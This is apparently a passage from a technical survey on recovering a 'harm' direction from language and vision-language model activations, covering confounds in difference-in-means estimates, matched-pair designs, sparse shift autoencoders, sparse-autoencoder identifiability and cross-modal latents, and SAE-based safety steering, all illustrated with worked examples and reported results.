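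The full theorem covers $n$ concepts at once and requires the base dataset plus typically $n+1$ filtered ones, or $n+2$ in total. For any two concepts, at least one dataset must be filtered on one but not the other. Researchers don't need to know which concepts each dataset was filtered on, because they can infer this from the data. The number of datasets needed doesn't depend on how many other hidden variables there are, so 7 datasets are enough to learn 5 concepts among 1,000 hidden variables, whereas most earlier theorems would require about 1,000. In a simulation with four concepts among eight hidden variables and a nonlinear function, the recovered concepts had an $R^2$ of 0.94 with the true ones.

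For harm, the assumption that is hard to meet is that the filter acts on harm alone, meaning that inputs with the same harm score must have the same mix of topics and styles in both datasets. Researchers often use data that clearly violate this assumption. For instance, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) fits a harm direction to 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset and 100 general-purpose instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Any difference between the two sources can then contribute to the direction.

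The theorem still holds if harm and topic are correlated in the base collection, because that correlation is part of $p(z)$ and cancels, which it does not do in a difference in means.

### What a difference in means estimates

Suppose that an activation is a sum of contributions from harm, topic and modality:

$$h = aH + bT + mM + \varepsilon.$$

Here $H$ is 1 for a harmful input, $T$ is 1 for one about chemistry, and $M$ is 1 for one with an image. Each is 0 otherwise. The vectors $a$, $b$ and $m$ are the corresponding directions, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with the same average in both labelled sets. Subtracting the averages gives

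$$v = a + \Delta_T\, b + \Delta_M\, m,$$

where $\Delta_T$ is the share of chemistry among the harmful inputs minus its share among the harmless ones, and $\Delta_M$ is the same difference for images.

Now let 80% of the harmful prompts and 20% of the harmless ones be about chemistry, and let all of them be text. Then $\Delta_T = 0.6$ and $\Delta_M = 0$, so $v = a + 0.6b$. If $a$ has length 1 and $b$ is perpendicular to it with length 2, the cosine between the estimate and the true harm direction is

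$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 1.2^2}} \approx 0.64.$$

Its cosine with the chemistry direction is 0.77, so the "harm direction" points more towards chemistry than towards harm. Using it as a probe, with the threshold halfway between the two averages (at 1.7), gives these results if there is no noise:

| Prompt | Score $v^\top h$ | Probe's label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless, other topic | 0 | harmless |
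| Harmful, other topic | 1 | harmless |
| Harmless, chemistry | 2.4 | harmful |
| Harmful, chemistry | 3.4 | harmful |

The probe is a chemistry detector with 80% accuracy. More data from the same source would not help, because the 0.6 comes from how the collection was assembled, not from sampling error. A trained probe could do better here, since all four kinds of prompt appear in the data and the direction $a$ separates them perfectly.

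Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of error in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They computed steering directions for ten concepts unrelated to harm, once from data with natural topic proportions and once from data with about 90% of the examples on one topic. Each direction was the target concept's mean activation minus the average of all the concepts' means. With the skewed data, the directions had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so the topic component was about 1.6 times as long as the rest of the steering direction. The steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency and relevance, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction raised it to 0.583, which is good evidence that the topic caused the loss.

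Xenos and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't need topic labels. It keeps only the directions along which the target concept's examples vary more than other concepts' examples do. This gave a score of 0.543 on the skewed data. The method works because examples of the other concepts also vary in topic, so it would help less with a topic that appears only among harmful examples.

The extra term can be anything that differs between the sets. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026), an age direction built from prompts such as "young woman" and "old man" also changed the gender of the people in generated images. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), the models succeeded on one class of logic questions almost exactly when they answered "contradiction", so a direction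 from failure to success mostly captured a preference for that word.

### Designs that remove a confound

Each term in the formula for $v$ suggests a way to remove it.

| Design | Removes | Can leave behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same share of each topic in both sets | $\Delta_T\, b$ | modality, wording |
| Same share of images in both sets | $\Delta_M\, m$ | topic, wording |
| Pairs with the same topic and modality | both terms | any other change that recurs across the pairs |
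| Several collections with different, known topic shares | $b$, by subtraction | differences that are the same in every collection |

To see how several collections help, add one in which chemistry makes up 30% of the harmful prompts and 50% of the harmless ones. Its estimate is $v_2 = a - 0.2b$. Combining it with the original estimate $v_1 = a + 0.6b$ gives

$$0.25\,v_1 + 0.75\,v_2 = a.$$

Computing these weights requires the topic shares. Without the shares, the two estimates show only that $a$ lies on the line through $v_1$ and $v_2$.

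Matched pairs control for topic without anyone having to measure it. Rajendran and colleagues argue that if the pairs are diverse, the differences unrelated to the concept average out, and the mean difference points in the concept's direction. Averaging removes differences whose direction varies from pair to pair, but a difference that recurs in the same direction stays in the mean however many pairs there are.

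Real pairs contain such recurring differences. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built 100 pairs for each of 11 categories of harm, with closely matched topics and sentence forms. One pair consists of two requests for a plan for a hidden indoor operation, one to grow illegal cannabis and the other to grow heirloom tomatoes. Averaging over many pairs should mostly remove the effect of these particular plants, but it may not remove the effect of words that signal wrongdoing, such as "illegal" or "stolen".

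A more serious problem is that Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. Refusal therefore differs in every pair, and its direction enters $v$ with a weight of 1. They took activations from the last token of the user's instruction, where earlier work had found harmfulness represented separately from refusal. That probably reduces the problem, but these pairs can't be used to check whether it does.

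Varying how a request is presented can help separate harmfulness from wording. *Counterfactual Neighborhood Risk Fields* (2026) uses pairs of VLM requests that share topic, entities, linguistic form and dependence on the image, but differ in the capability the user asks for. It also includes several versions of each task with the same label, which shows how much activations change when only the presentation changes.

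Image pairs are harder to make. When Helbling and colleagues edited unsafe images to make them safe, an automatic check rejected 72% of the edits for failing to change the right things, and human reviewers rejected 23% of the rest, which left 1,510 pairs. All the edits go from unsafe to safe, so every safe image has been edited, and a direction computed from these pairs could partly represent traces of the editing software. Editing some safe images into unsafe ones would break the link between safety and editing, although Helbling and colleagues found that such edits looked less realistic.

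A good way to deal with this is to combine two types of pair with different flaws. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 image pairs, in which the request stays the same and only a small area of the picture changes, and 57 text pairs, in which the picture stays the same and one word of the request changes. In one text pair, the user asks about standing "behind" or "beyond" a railing at a cliff edge. Neither editing traces in the image pairs nor the changed words in the text pairs can explain a direction that both sets share. At the layer where the verdict reaches the final token, the directions from the two sets had a cosine similarity of 0.92 in all three VLMs tested.

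In both types of pair, the answer word was still confounded with safety, because the model had to answer "Yes" for safe and "No" for unsafe. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two words and recomputed the direction. In two of the models, the new direction was similar to the original, with cosines of 0.67 to 0.80, so the answer word explains only part of the direction.

No design can separate harm from a topic if every request on that topic is labeled harmful. If annotators label every request about nerve agents harmful, there is no harmless request on that topic to use in a pair, and balancing the shares would mean removing the topic. Only the sum $a + b$ can be measured from the activations for these requests, and any division of it into harm and topic fits equally well. A researcher can estimate the harm term $a$ from other topics and assume that it applies to nerve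 agents, but can't test that assumption with the data on nerve agents.

### Pairs with several unknown changes

Carefully matched pairs are expensive, and looser ones may be enough. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, allow the two texts in a pair to differ in several concepts without any record of which. They assume that the activation is a linear function of the concepts, $h = Ac$, so the difference within a pair is

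$$\Delta h = A\,\Delta c.$$

Concepts that never change within a pair are absent from the difference $\Delta h$ between the pair's representations. A Sparse Shift Autoencoder (SSAE) learns linear maps with offsets that convert each $\Delta h$ into a list of numbers and back. During training, the average number of non-zero entries must stay below a limit.

The limit rules out entries that mix harm and topic. Suppose that a third of the pairs change only harm, a third change only topic, and a third change both by varying amounts. If one entry of the list represents harm and the other represents topic, an average of $(1+1+2)/3 = 4/3$ entries are non-zero. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, changing either harm or topic alone affects both entries, so the average is 2 and a limit of 4/3 excludes this rotation. Joshi and colleagues prove that the limit leaves only the order and scale of the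 entries undetermined.

The theorem sets the limit to the true average number of changes, which nobody knows for real text. It also requires each concept that changes to have its own direction in the activations, which no combination of the other concepts' directions can reproduce. For each concept, every other concept must change in at least one of the pairs that leave it unchanged, so the method couldn't separate harm from chemistry if the two always changed together. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously, which excludes concepts that are either on or off.

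Without the limit, the same method recovers the concepts only up to an invertible matrix. This is a problem for steering. With a harm direction $a$ and a topic direction $b$, the learned vectors might be

$$u_1 = a + b, \qquad u_2 = b - a.$$

Adding $u_1$ raises both harm and chemistry, while adding $u_2$ raises chemistry and lowers harm. The combination $(u_1 - u_2)/2$ changes only harm, but finding it requires pairs that differ in a single known concept. With ten concepts, each learned vector could change all ten.

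The experiments used final-layer activations from text-only models. The scores below are average correlations between each labelled concept and the learned entry matched to it, for Google's Gemma-2-2B. The baselines are ordinary sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite single activations, rather than differences between activations, as sums of a few learned directions.

| Dataset | SSAE | Best ordinary sparse autoencoder | Linear probe trained on labels |
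| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two correlated concepts, one change per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

SSAEs have a large advantage on the simple dataset with correlated concepts, where one concept changes at a time. On the refusal dataset, which is the most closely related to harmfulness, their advantage is smaller than the variation between runs, and labels help far more than sparsity.

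In one test, a learned direction for changing English to French also transferred well from words for occupations to words for household objects. Directions from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. But better identification did not always mean better steering. When Joshi and colleagues gave the network more entries than there were changing concepts, the correlation with the true concepts fell substantially while steering became more accurate.

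### A subspace without its axes

Recovery up to an invertible matrix is still useful because the data determine a subspace (the set of all combinations of certain directions), though not the axes within it.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, prove a result of this kind for a family of prediction tasks. Each task $t$ predicts a label $y$ from an input vector $x$ using weights $U\beta_t$, where the columns of $U$ span a subspace common to all the tasks. If the inputs have mean zero and known covariance $\Lambda$, then

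$$\Lambda^{-1}\,\mathbb E[xy \mid t] = U\beta_t.$$

The labelled data give the weights for each task, and the weights from enough different tasks determine the whole subspace. But the axes within that subspace remain arbitrary, since any rotation $R$ leaves the weights unchanged, as $U\beta_t = (UR)(R^\top\beta_t)$ shows.

Labels for the four types of danger that Zhou and colleagues list would likewise identify the subspace those types span, but would not show whether one axis within it represents general harm.

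Park and colleagues chose a general harm axis by pooling pairs from all their categories. They then removed the component along this axis from each category's direction, leaving a residual perpendicular to it. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the residual for hate, harassment and violence to harmless instructions raised the share that the model judged potentially harmful by 60.6 percentage points. The residual for illegal activity raised it by 5.1 points.

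Park and colleagues conclude that some residuals carry harmfulness beyond the meaning of the category. However, nearly every instance of hate is harmful, so adding a purely topical "hate" component to an instruction could also make it seem harmful. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

A subspace can be useful even if no one knows what each direction in it represents. Tang and colleagues scrambled the worked examples in prompts for Llama-3-8B, which lowered its accuracy. They then restored the original activations only within a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions out of 4,096. This recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while restoring everything outside the subspace recovered none. The tasks concerned facts rather than harm, but a developer could similarly monitor a harm subspace as a whole, without deciding which direction in it is general harm.

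Han, Matthes and Shen (2026) prove in *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA* that three or more views of the same thing, such as an image, a caption and a recording, can also be used to identify their shared subspace, up to rotation, without labels. The proof assumes Gaussian factors and leaves out whatever appears in only one view.

### Can harm change while everything else stays fixed?

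The guarantee from Shu and colleagues requires pairs that share every factor except harm. If the image, the request, the intent and the rules together determine harm, no such pair exists, because harm can't change unless at least one of them does.

Changing the policy while keeping the image the same comes closest to isolating harmfulness. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined 265 images with 28 written policies, and 262 of the images were acceptable under some policies but not others. The labels follow mechanically from the policy and a list of facts about the image, so they don't depend on annotators' opinions about harm.

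These comparisons keep the image fixed but change the policy, which is part of the prompt. A difference in means would therefore include the effect of the policies' wording. Averaging over many policies would remove the effect of any one policy's wording, but perhaps not the effect of strict language in general.

This design also requires models to apply the policy, and many do so poorly. Song and colleagues scored models on whether they changed their verdict correctly when the policy changed. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 50.6 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 scored 45.5, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained on such comparisons scored 72.1. In a model that mostly ignores the policy, a direction estimated from ordinary safety labels probably tracks whether content is risky rather than whether the policy allows it.

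Harm therefore can't be a factor in the sense of something that a researcher can adjust on its own. It could still be a quantity that many different changes of content affect in the same way, and the conditions for SSAEs allow for this. Suppose that $d$ measures how dangerous a place is, $r$ measures how vigorous the planned activity is, and

$$\text{harm} = d \cdot r.$$

No pair changes harm alone. But moving a runner from a walkway to a cliff changes danger $d$ and harm but not vigour $r$, and planning a faster run on the cliff changes $r$ and harm but not $d$. Danger or vigour can also change without affecting harm if the other is zero. These pairs satisfy the condition about which concepts change together. If danger and vigour vary by degrees, and the model stores harm along its own direction, the theorem can separate all three.

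Matched pairs would not identify harm as a separate factor if harm were the sum $d + r$ of danger and vigour. Every change in harm would then equal the change in danger plus the change in vigour, so the pairs would reveal only two independent directions, not three.

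## Sparse autoencoders on image and text representations

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, whose entries are called latents. SAEs need no labels or matched pairs, so if a model stored harmfulness along its own direction, one latent might represent it even if nobody had looked for it.

The calculation has two steps:

$$z = \sigma(Wh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz = z_1 d_1 + \dots + z_m d_m.$$

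The encoder computes a score for each of the $m$ latents, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder then multiplies each latent's direction $d_j$ by its score and adds up the results. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $D$ to make the error $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$ small on average. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest scores, often a few dozen. Other SAEs set only the negative scores to zero but add a penalty proportional to the sum of the scores. Researchers interpret a latent by looking at the inputs that give it the highest scores.

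Sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few active latents. Because this objective does not reward latents for matching the model's own factors, a match depends on further assumptions.

### When an SAE recovers the true features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, assume that each activation is a sum of $n$ feature directions, where $n$ is larger than the number of entries in the activation. Each feature is absent with probability $S$, independently of the others. They prove that an optimal SAE recovers all the features, apart from their order, under three conditions:

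- The features are extremely sparse ($S$ approaches 1).
- The SAE has at least $n$ latents.
- No two feature directions have a positive dot product, which limits how much they interfere.

They also prove that this solution is the only one when the SAE has exactly $n$ latents.

Sparsity matters because features interfere when they are active together. Suppose the encoder has learned the correct directions and only one feature is active. That feature gets its full score, while every other latent gets a score of zero or less, which $\sigma$ removes. This can fail when several features are active. The example below uses Cui and colleagues' numbers, with invented labels for a photo of an operation.

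| Feature | Direction | True value | SAE's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indoors | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blood | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Medical setting | (0, −1) | 0.8 | 0 |

In a photo of blood in a medical setting, the directions that represent blood and the setting are opposite and mostly cancel in the activation. The SAE detects a little blood and no medical setting, although the medical setting makes the photo acceptable.

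The theorem avoids this problem only because, as $S$ approaches 1, almost no input has two active features. If a cliff and a plan to run each appear independently in 1% of inputs, they appear together in 0.01%, and those inputs barely affect the loss. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee about harm that arises from a combination of features. Harmfulness also violates the assumption that features are independent.

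Training may not find the optimal SAE either. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove that a particular training algorithm recovers the features, assuming that activations are sparse mixtures of them. The algorithm adjusts each latent's offset $b_j$ to control how often the latent is active.

### Why a general harm latent may be missing

Even if a model represents harm in general, an SAE may have no latent for it. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that an optimal dictionary has no latent that is active only when another latent is active. If all hateful requests are harmful, a latent for hateful requests would be active only when a general harm latent was active, so an optimal dictionary can't contain both.

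The penalty on the scores explains why. Suppose a model represents harm, hate and fraud along perpendicular directions $a$, $b$ and $c$ of length 1. A hateful request has the activation $a + b$ and a fraudulent one $a + c$. Two dictionaries reconstruct both perfectly:

| Latent directions | Active latents per request | Sum of scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $a$, $b$ and $c$ | 2 | 2 |
| $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a+c)/\sqrt2$ | 1 | 1.41 |

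The sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary, which has one latent for harmful hate and one for harmful fraud but none for harm in general. The harm direction is present only as the component that the two latents share.

Wider SAEs are more likely to split a broad latent into several narrower ones. Dorrell describes how a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, splits in a larger SAE into separate latents for digits, letters and other characters. A narrow SAE has fewer latents and may keep the broad one. So if a wide SAE has no harm latent, that is weak evidence that the model has no harm direction.

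Dorrell's conditions describe ideal dictionaries. In Dorrell's tests, real SAEs met the conditions on their training data but increasingly failed to meet them on data that differed from it. Datasets of harmful requests usually differ a lot from the web text or captions used to train SAEs.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

If the data determined the latents, training an SAE twice with different random seeds would give the same result. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines identifiability this way, requiring two runs to produce nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same scores for each input, apart from the order and signs of the latents.

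The second requirement does not follow from the first. Take a dictionary with the directions $(1,0)$ for "knife", $(0,1)$ for "person" and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ for "assault", and allow two active latents. The activation $(2,1)$ then has at least two exact descriptions:

$$(2,1) = 2\,(1,0) + 1\,(0,1) = 1\,(1,0) + \sqrt2\cdot\tfrac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}.$$

Two encoders with identical dictionaries could decompose the same input differently, one into a knife and a person and the other into a knife and an assault, with no error in either case. Nelson and colleagues prove that such ambiguous dictionaries exist even in realistic dimensions.

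They also give conditions under which both the dictionary and the scores are nearly identifiable. The reconstruction error must be low, latents that occur in the same input or in any two inputs must have nearly perpendicular directions, and latents must occur in sufficiently varied combinations. The last condition fails if two latents always occur together.

To see how far real SAEs are from this ideal, Nelson and colleagues trained several, each with 4,096 latents, of which 40 could be active at once. They then matched the latents from each pair of runs and compared them.

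| Model that supplied the activations | Mean cosine of matched directions | Overlap of active latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M (text) | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| DINOv2 (images) | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. An overlap of 0.40 means that roughly 23 of the 40 latents active in each run match. Allowing negative scores raised the overlap on Pythia to 0.63, but a more powerful encoder lowered it to 0.38 while reconstructing the activations better. Low reconstruction error therefore does not reliably indicate that a latent would reappear in another run.

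Rarely used latents are the least reliable. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained five SAEs on the image-text model SigLIP2 and found a mean cosine of only 0.16 between matched latents from different SAEs. But 512 of the 4,096 latents accounted for about 99% of the total activation, and the mean for those was 0.92. Some of the unstable latents had a clear meaning, such as "yaks". The training data came from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photos in which dangerous scenes are uncommon, so a latent for such scenes would probably be unstable too.

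### Latents that respond to one modality

Contrastive training brings the embeddings (vectors) of matching images and captions closer together, but image and text embeddings remain in different regions of the space, a separation called the modality gap.

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on 600,000 COCO embeddings from each of four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. For each latent $j$, they calculated the share of its activation that came from images:

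$$\text{modality score}_j = \frac{\mathbb E_{\text{image}}[z_j]}{\mathbb E_{\text{image}}[z_j] + \mathbb E_{\text{text}}[z_j]}.$$

A latent that responds equally to images and text scores 0.5. In all four models, most latents scored close to 0 or 1, including nearly all of the most heavily used ones. At first sight, this suggests that the models have hardly any concepts shared between images and text.

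Papadimitriou and colleagues used the direction of each latent as a classifier to separate image embeddings from text embeddings. Many directions did little better than chance, so they did not simply represent modality, even though their latents activated for only one modality.

The cut-off in the encoder can produce this mismatch. Suppose a latent scores 0.32 on photos of surfboards and 0.28 on captions about them, and needs 0.30 to be among the $k$ largest. It then activates on every such photo and no such caption, although the scores differ by only 0.04. Likewise, a harm latent that activates only on text could reflect a direction that is also present in images, but slightly weaker.

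Separate latents can still be related. Papadimitriou and colleagues measured the link between each pair of latents by multiplying how strongly the two are active together on matching images and captions by the cosine between their directions. For example, a visual latent for surfboards was linked to a group of text latents for related descriptions. A researcher looking for harm across modalities should therefore look for linked groups as well as single latents.

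### A penalty that favours shared latents

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, argue that ordinary SAEs hide shared structure. They start from the assumption that a truly shared concept has the same average squared activation in images and text. To encourage this, they add a term that rewards similar scores for an image and its caption:

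$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{SAE}} - \beta\,\mathbb E\big[\cos(z_{\text{image}}, z_{\text{text}})\big].$$

With a small weight $\beta$, around 0.0001, the penalty made most latents respond to both modalities. The share of variance that the SAE reconstructed fell by at most 0.022 across six encoders. Dhimoïla and colleagues also measured the ratio of image-caption similarity from shared latents to that from single-modality latents. The penalty raised this ratio from 0.33 to 4.2 for one version of CLIP, and by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9 for the other five encoders.

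Removing the single-modality latents from the embeddings nearly closed the modality gap, whereas shifting the average image and text embeddings to the same point left the two groups visibly separate. Retrieval of matching images and captions barely worsened for five of the six encoders but worsened more for the sixth, a CLIP model. The removed latents often represented details such as bad cropping in photos or patterns of names in text.

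Two SAEs can reconstruct the same embeddings almost equally well, one with mostly separate latents for images and text and the other with mostly shared ones. Reconstruction alone therefore does not show which description fits the model, or that a model lacks a shared representation when an SAE has no shared latent for it. The SAE with mostly shared latents supports retrieval better, but this is not enough to prefer its description, because Dhimoïla and colleagues chose the penalty to produce shared latents, and removing latents tests only the SAE's reconstructions, not the original embeddings.

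The paper's tests on artificial data partly address the concern that the penalty invents shared latents. The penalty did not change how well the SAE recovered matching concepts that had different directions in the two modalities, but it helped when the directions were the same, a case the ordinary SAE handled badly. Its value for real models therefore depends on whether matching concepts have the same direction in images and text.

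### One concept, two directions

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, allow the directions to differ. They write the embeddings of a matching image and text as

$$x = \Phi z = \sum_{i=1}^n z_i\,\phi_i, \qquad y = \Psi z = \sum_{i=1}^n z_i\,\psi_i.$$

The list $z$ records how strongly each of $n$ concepts is present, and it is the same for the image and the text. Concept $i$ has the direction $\phi_i$ in images and $\psi_i$ in text, each of length 1.

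If every concept had the same direction in both modalities, $x$ and $y$ would be identical. Real image and text embeddings differ, so Lee and colleagues conclude that at least one concept has two directions. This argument holds only if the caption expresses exactly the same concepts as the image. Real captions leave out much of what an image shows, which would also make the embeddings differ. Measurements of the directions are therefore better evidence.

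Lee and colleagues trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings for each of four encoders: CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2. They treated two latents as representing the same concept if they tended to be active on matching images and captions. Latents whose activity matched more closely tended to have more similar directions. But even latents with a correlation above 0.8 had clearly different directions, and larger versions of the encoders gave similar results.

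They also checked this with human labels. They chose 65 object categories that COCO's annotators had marked in at least 50 images and that at least 50 captions mentioned. For each category, they found the image latent that best picked out images containing the object and the text latent that best picked out captions mentioning it. The mean cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the two latents' directions was 0.511, or an angle of about 61 degrees, so the directions are related but far from identical.

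Part of this distance comes from the instability of SAEs, which Lee and colleagues measured by training two SAEs per modality and comparing latents with a correlation of at least 0.6.

| Latents compared | Mean cosine distance |
| --- | --- |
| Image and image, from two runs | 0.168 |
| Text and text, from two runs | 0.170 |
| Image and text | 0.560 |
| Image and text, both in the most stable 10% | 0.34 |
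| Image and text, both in the most stable 5% | 0.27 |

Among the most stable latents, the distance between modalities is only about half the overall figure. It seems likely that noise inflates the 0.511 as well. But the stable latents may also represent more common concepts, and there is a reason to expect those to be better aligned. Contrastive training increases the average similarity of matching pairs, which for sparse concepts is roughly proportional to

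$$\sum_i \phi_i^\top\psi_i\;\mathbb E[z_i^2].$$

A concept that appears in one in 10 pairs contributes 100 times as much to this sum as an equally strong concept that appears in one in 1,000. Training therefore pushes the common concept's image and text directions together much more strongly. Many kinds of harmful content are rare in captioned photos, so their image and text directions may be further apart than those of dogs or buses.

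### What an SAE does with two directions

Lee and colleagues also worked out that if an SAE trained on both modalities has at least $2n$ latents and such concepts are extremely sparse, the best reconstruction uses one latent for each image direction and another for each text direction. Each concept then has two latents, even though it is a single entry in $z$.

A calculation for one concept shows why. Let $\rho = \phi^\top\psi$ be the cosine between its two directions. Two separate latents reconstruct both modalities perfectly. The best single latent points halfway between the directions and loses a fraction

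$$\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

of the squared length in each modality. With the average cosine for the COCO categories, $\rho = 0.489$, the loss is about 26%. An SAE that minimises reconstruction error will therefore keep the two latents separate if it can.

With fewer than $2n$ latents, some directions have to share a latent. If the concepts are equally strong, the SAE tends to merge directions that are close together, regardless of their meaning. For example, if the image directions for a knife and a pair of scissors have a cosine of 0.8, while the image and text directions for a knife have a cosine of 0.49, merging the two image directions adds less reconstruction error. The SAE may then produce one latent for "photo of a knife or scissors" and another for the word "knife". Reducing the number of latents therefore does not reliably find shared concepts. Many SAEs also have latents that never activate,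 so their effective number of latents is smaller than it appears.

The penalty from Dhimoïla and colleagues can force a merger. In the one-concept case, Lee and colleagues prove that a version of it favours a single shared latent once its weight exceeds

$$\frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho},$$

which is 0.69 for $\rho = 0.489$. Dhimoïla and colleagues used a far smaller weight, but they scaled the scores differently, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

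On real CLIP embeddings, Lee and colleagues found that this penalty achieved little. They counted how many of the 65 categories had the same latent, or a matched pair of latents, in images and text:

| Method | Categories matched |
| --- | --- |
| One SAE for both modalities | 16 |
| One SAE with Dhimoïla and colleagues' penalty | 18 |
| One SAE with a penalty that encourages images and text to use the same few latents | 5 |
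| Separate SAEs, with latents matched afterwards | 29 |

The last method, from Lee and colleagues, trains each SAE without a penalty and then pairs latents that are active on the same examples. It left the directions unchanged and raised the share of images for which the correct caption ranked first from 6.1% to 16.0%. This comparison doesn't settle whether the penalty is worse, because Dhimoïla and colleagues used a different type of encoder in their SAE.

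Even the best method matched no more than half of these ordinary objects. In another test, run once, pairing latents one to one ranked the correct caption first for 18.7% of images, while rotating the whole set of image scores to fit the text scores did so for 25.5%. The rotation can relate one image latent to several text latents, so its higher score may mean that some concepts correspond as groups of latents, like the surfboards.

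A model could represent the same danger in photos and sentences using two different directions, and an SAE would then normally give it two latents. The absence of a shared latent therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks a shared concept of harm. To link the two latents, a researcher would need to show that they respond to the same harmful cases across many topics. Finding a shared latent doesn't prove there is a shared concept either, since an SAE can merge directions that are close but mean different things.

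None of these three studies of image-text spaces tested harmfulness. They mainly tested objects, colours and activities, which are visible in a photo, unlike intent or rules. Most of the models were encoders that process images and text separately. In a VLM, the same language-model layers process both, which might bring the image and text directions for a concept closer together.

### Safety concepts in vision-language models

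In 2024, Anthropic reported using SAEs to find latents in its language model Claude 3 Sonnet that were active for both text about a thing and images of it.

*DACO* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies SAEs directly to safety in VLMs. Its method, Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control, starts with 15,661 concepts named by nouns from the WordNet dictionary database, such as "bomb", "refusal" and "cheesecake". For each concept, it uses CLIP to find 50 captioned images that match and 50 that do not, which gives a dataset of more than 400,000 examples. The concept's direction is the difference between the two sets' mean activations at the last token.

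Every example pairs an image with a caption, so the resulting direction combines both modalities. It can't show whether images alone and captions alone would have produced the same direction.

Luo and colleagues initialized an SAE's dictionary with these directions, then trained it on activations from captioned images. To decide which latents to suppress, they had a larger VLM rate each concept, according to the supplement to *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs*. One category was for "Sensitive, Harmful, or Undesirable Concepts that Need Removal" and another was for benign concepts. They averaged the directions of the top-rated undesirable concepts and put every latent close to that average in the undesirable group. They formed a desirable group in the same way.

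While the VLM writes the first 50 tokens of its answer, the method changes its activations in two ways:

$$\hat h = h - \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{undesirable}} z_j d_j + \gamma \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{desirable}} d_j.$$

The first sum removes whatever the undesirable latents contribute. The second adds a fixed amount of every desirable latent, with $\gamma = 0.7$.

This made all three VLMs much safer on two benchmarks of harmful requests, JailBreakV-28K and MM-SafetyBench. For the safety scores below, an automatic judge scored each answer 1 if it was safe, 0.5 if controversial and 0 if unsafe. MMMU tests general ability with multiple-choice questions about images.

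| Model | JailBreakV-28K | MM-SafetyBench | MMMU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.54 → 0.84 | 0.65 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.52 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.20 → 0.80 | 0.67 → 1.00 | 0.35 → 0.33 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.65 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.99 | 0.66 → 0.62 |

Adding and subtracting 20 of the original concept directions was less effective on both benchmarks and reduced MMMU scores more, to 0.44 for Qwen. It also raised Qwen's refusal rate on MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that look risky, from 9% to 18%, compared with 11% for the more complex method.

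Qwen's scores on JailBreakV-28K improved in all 16 categories of harm, including fraud, malware, animal abuse and bias. Either one general harm direction or a collection of narrower ones could explain this.

The geometry of the group slightly favours the first explanation, because the method acts on a fairly narrow range of directions. Luo and colleagues included a latent only if its cosine distance from the average was at most 0.11, or 27 degrees. Any two latents in the group are therefore at most 54 degrees apart, while typical latents in these dictionaries are almost perpendicular.

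But the centre of that bundle is an average over many content concepts. In the earlier example with hate and fraud, averaging the two activations $a + b$ and $a + c$ gives $a + (b+c)/2$, whose cosine with the harm direction $a$ is 0.82. Averaging over more types of harm brings the result closer to $a$. But the average also includes anything else the undesirable concepts share, such as violence, strong emotion or an unpleasant tone, because Luo and colleagues did not match the two groups of concepts on these features.

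They do report that concepts with similar desirability ratings tend to have similar directions. Of the 1% of concepts rated most desirable, 72% had a nearest neighbour also in the top 1%. However, directions also cluster by topic, with foods near foods and clothes near clothes. If the larger VLM rated most foods as desirable, clustering by topic alone could produce the 72% figure.

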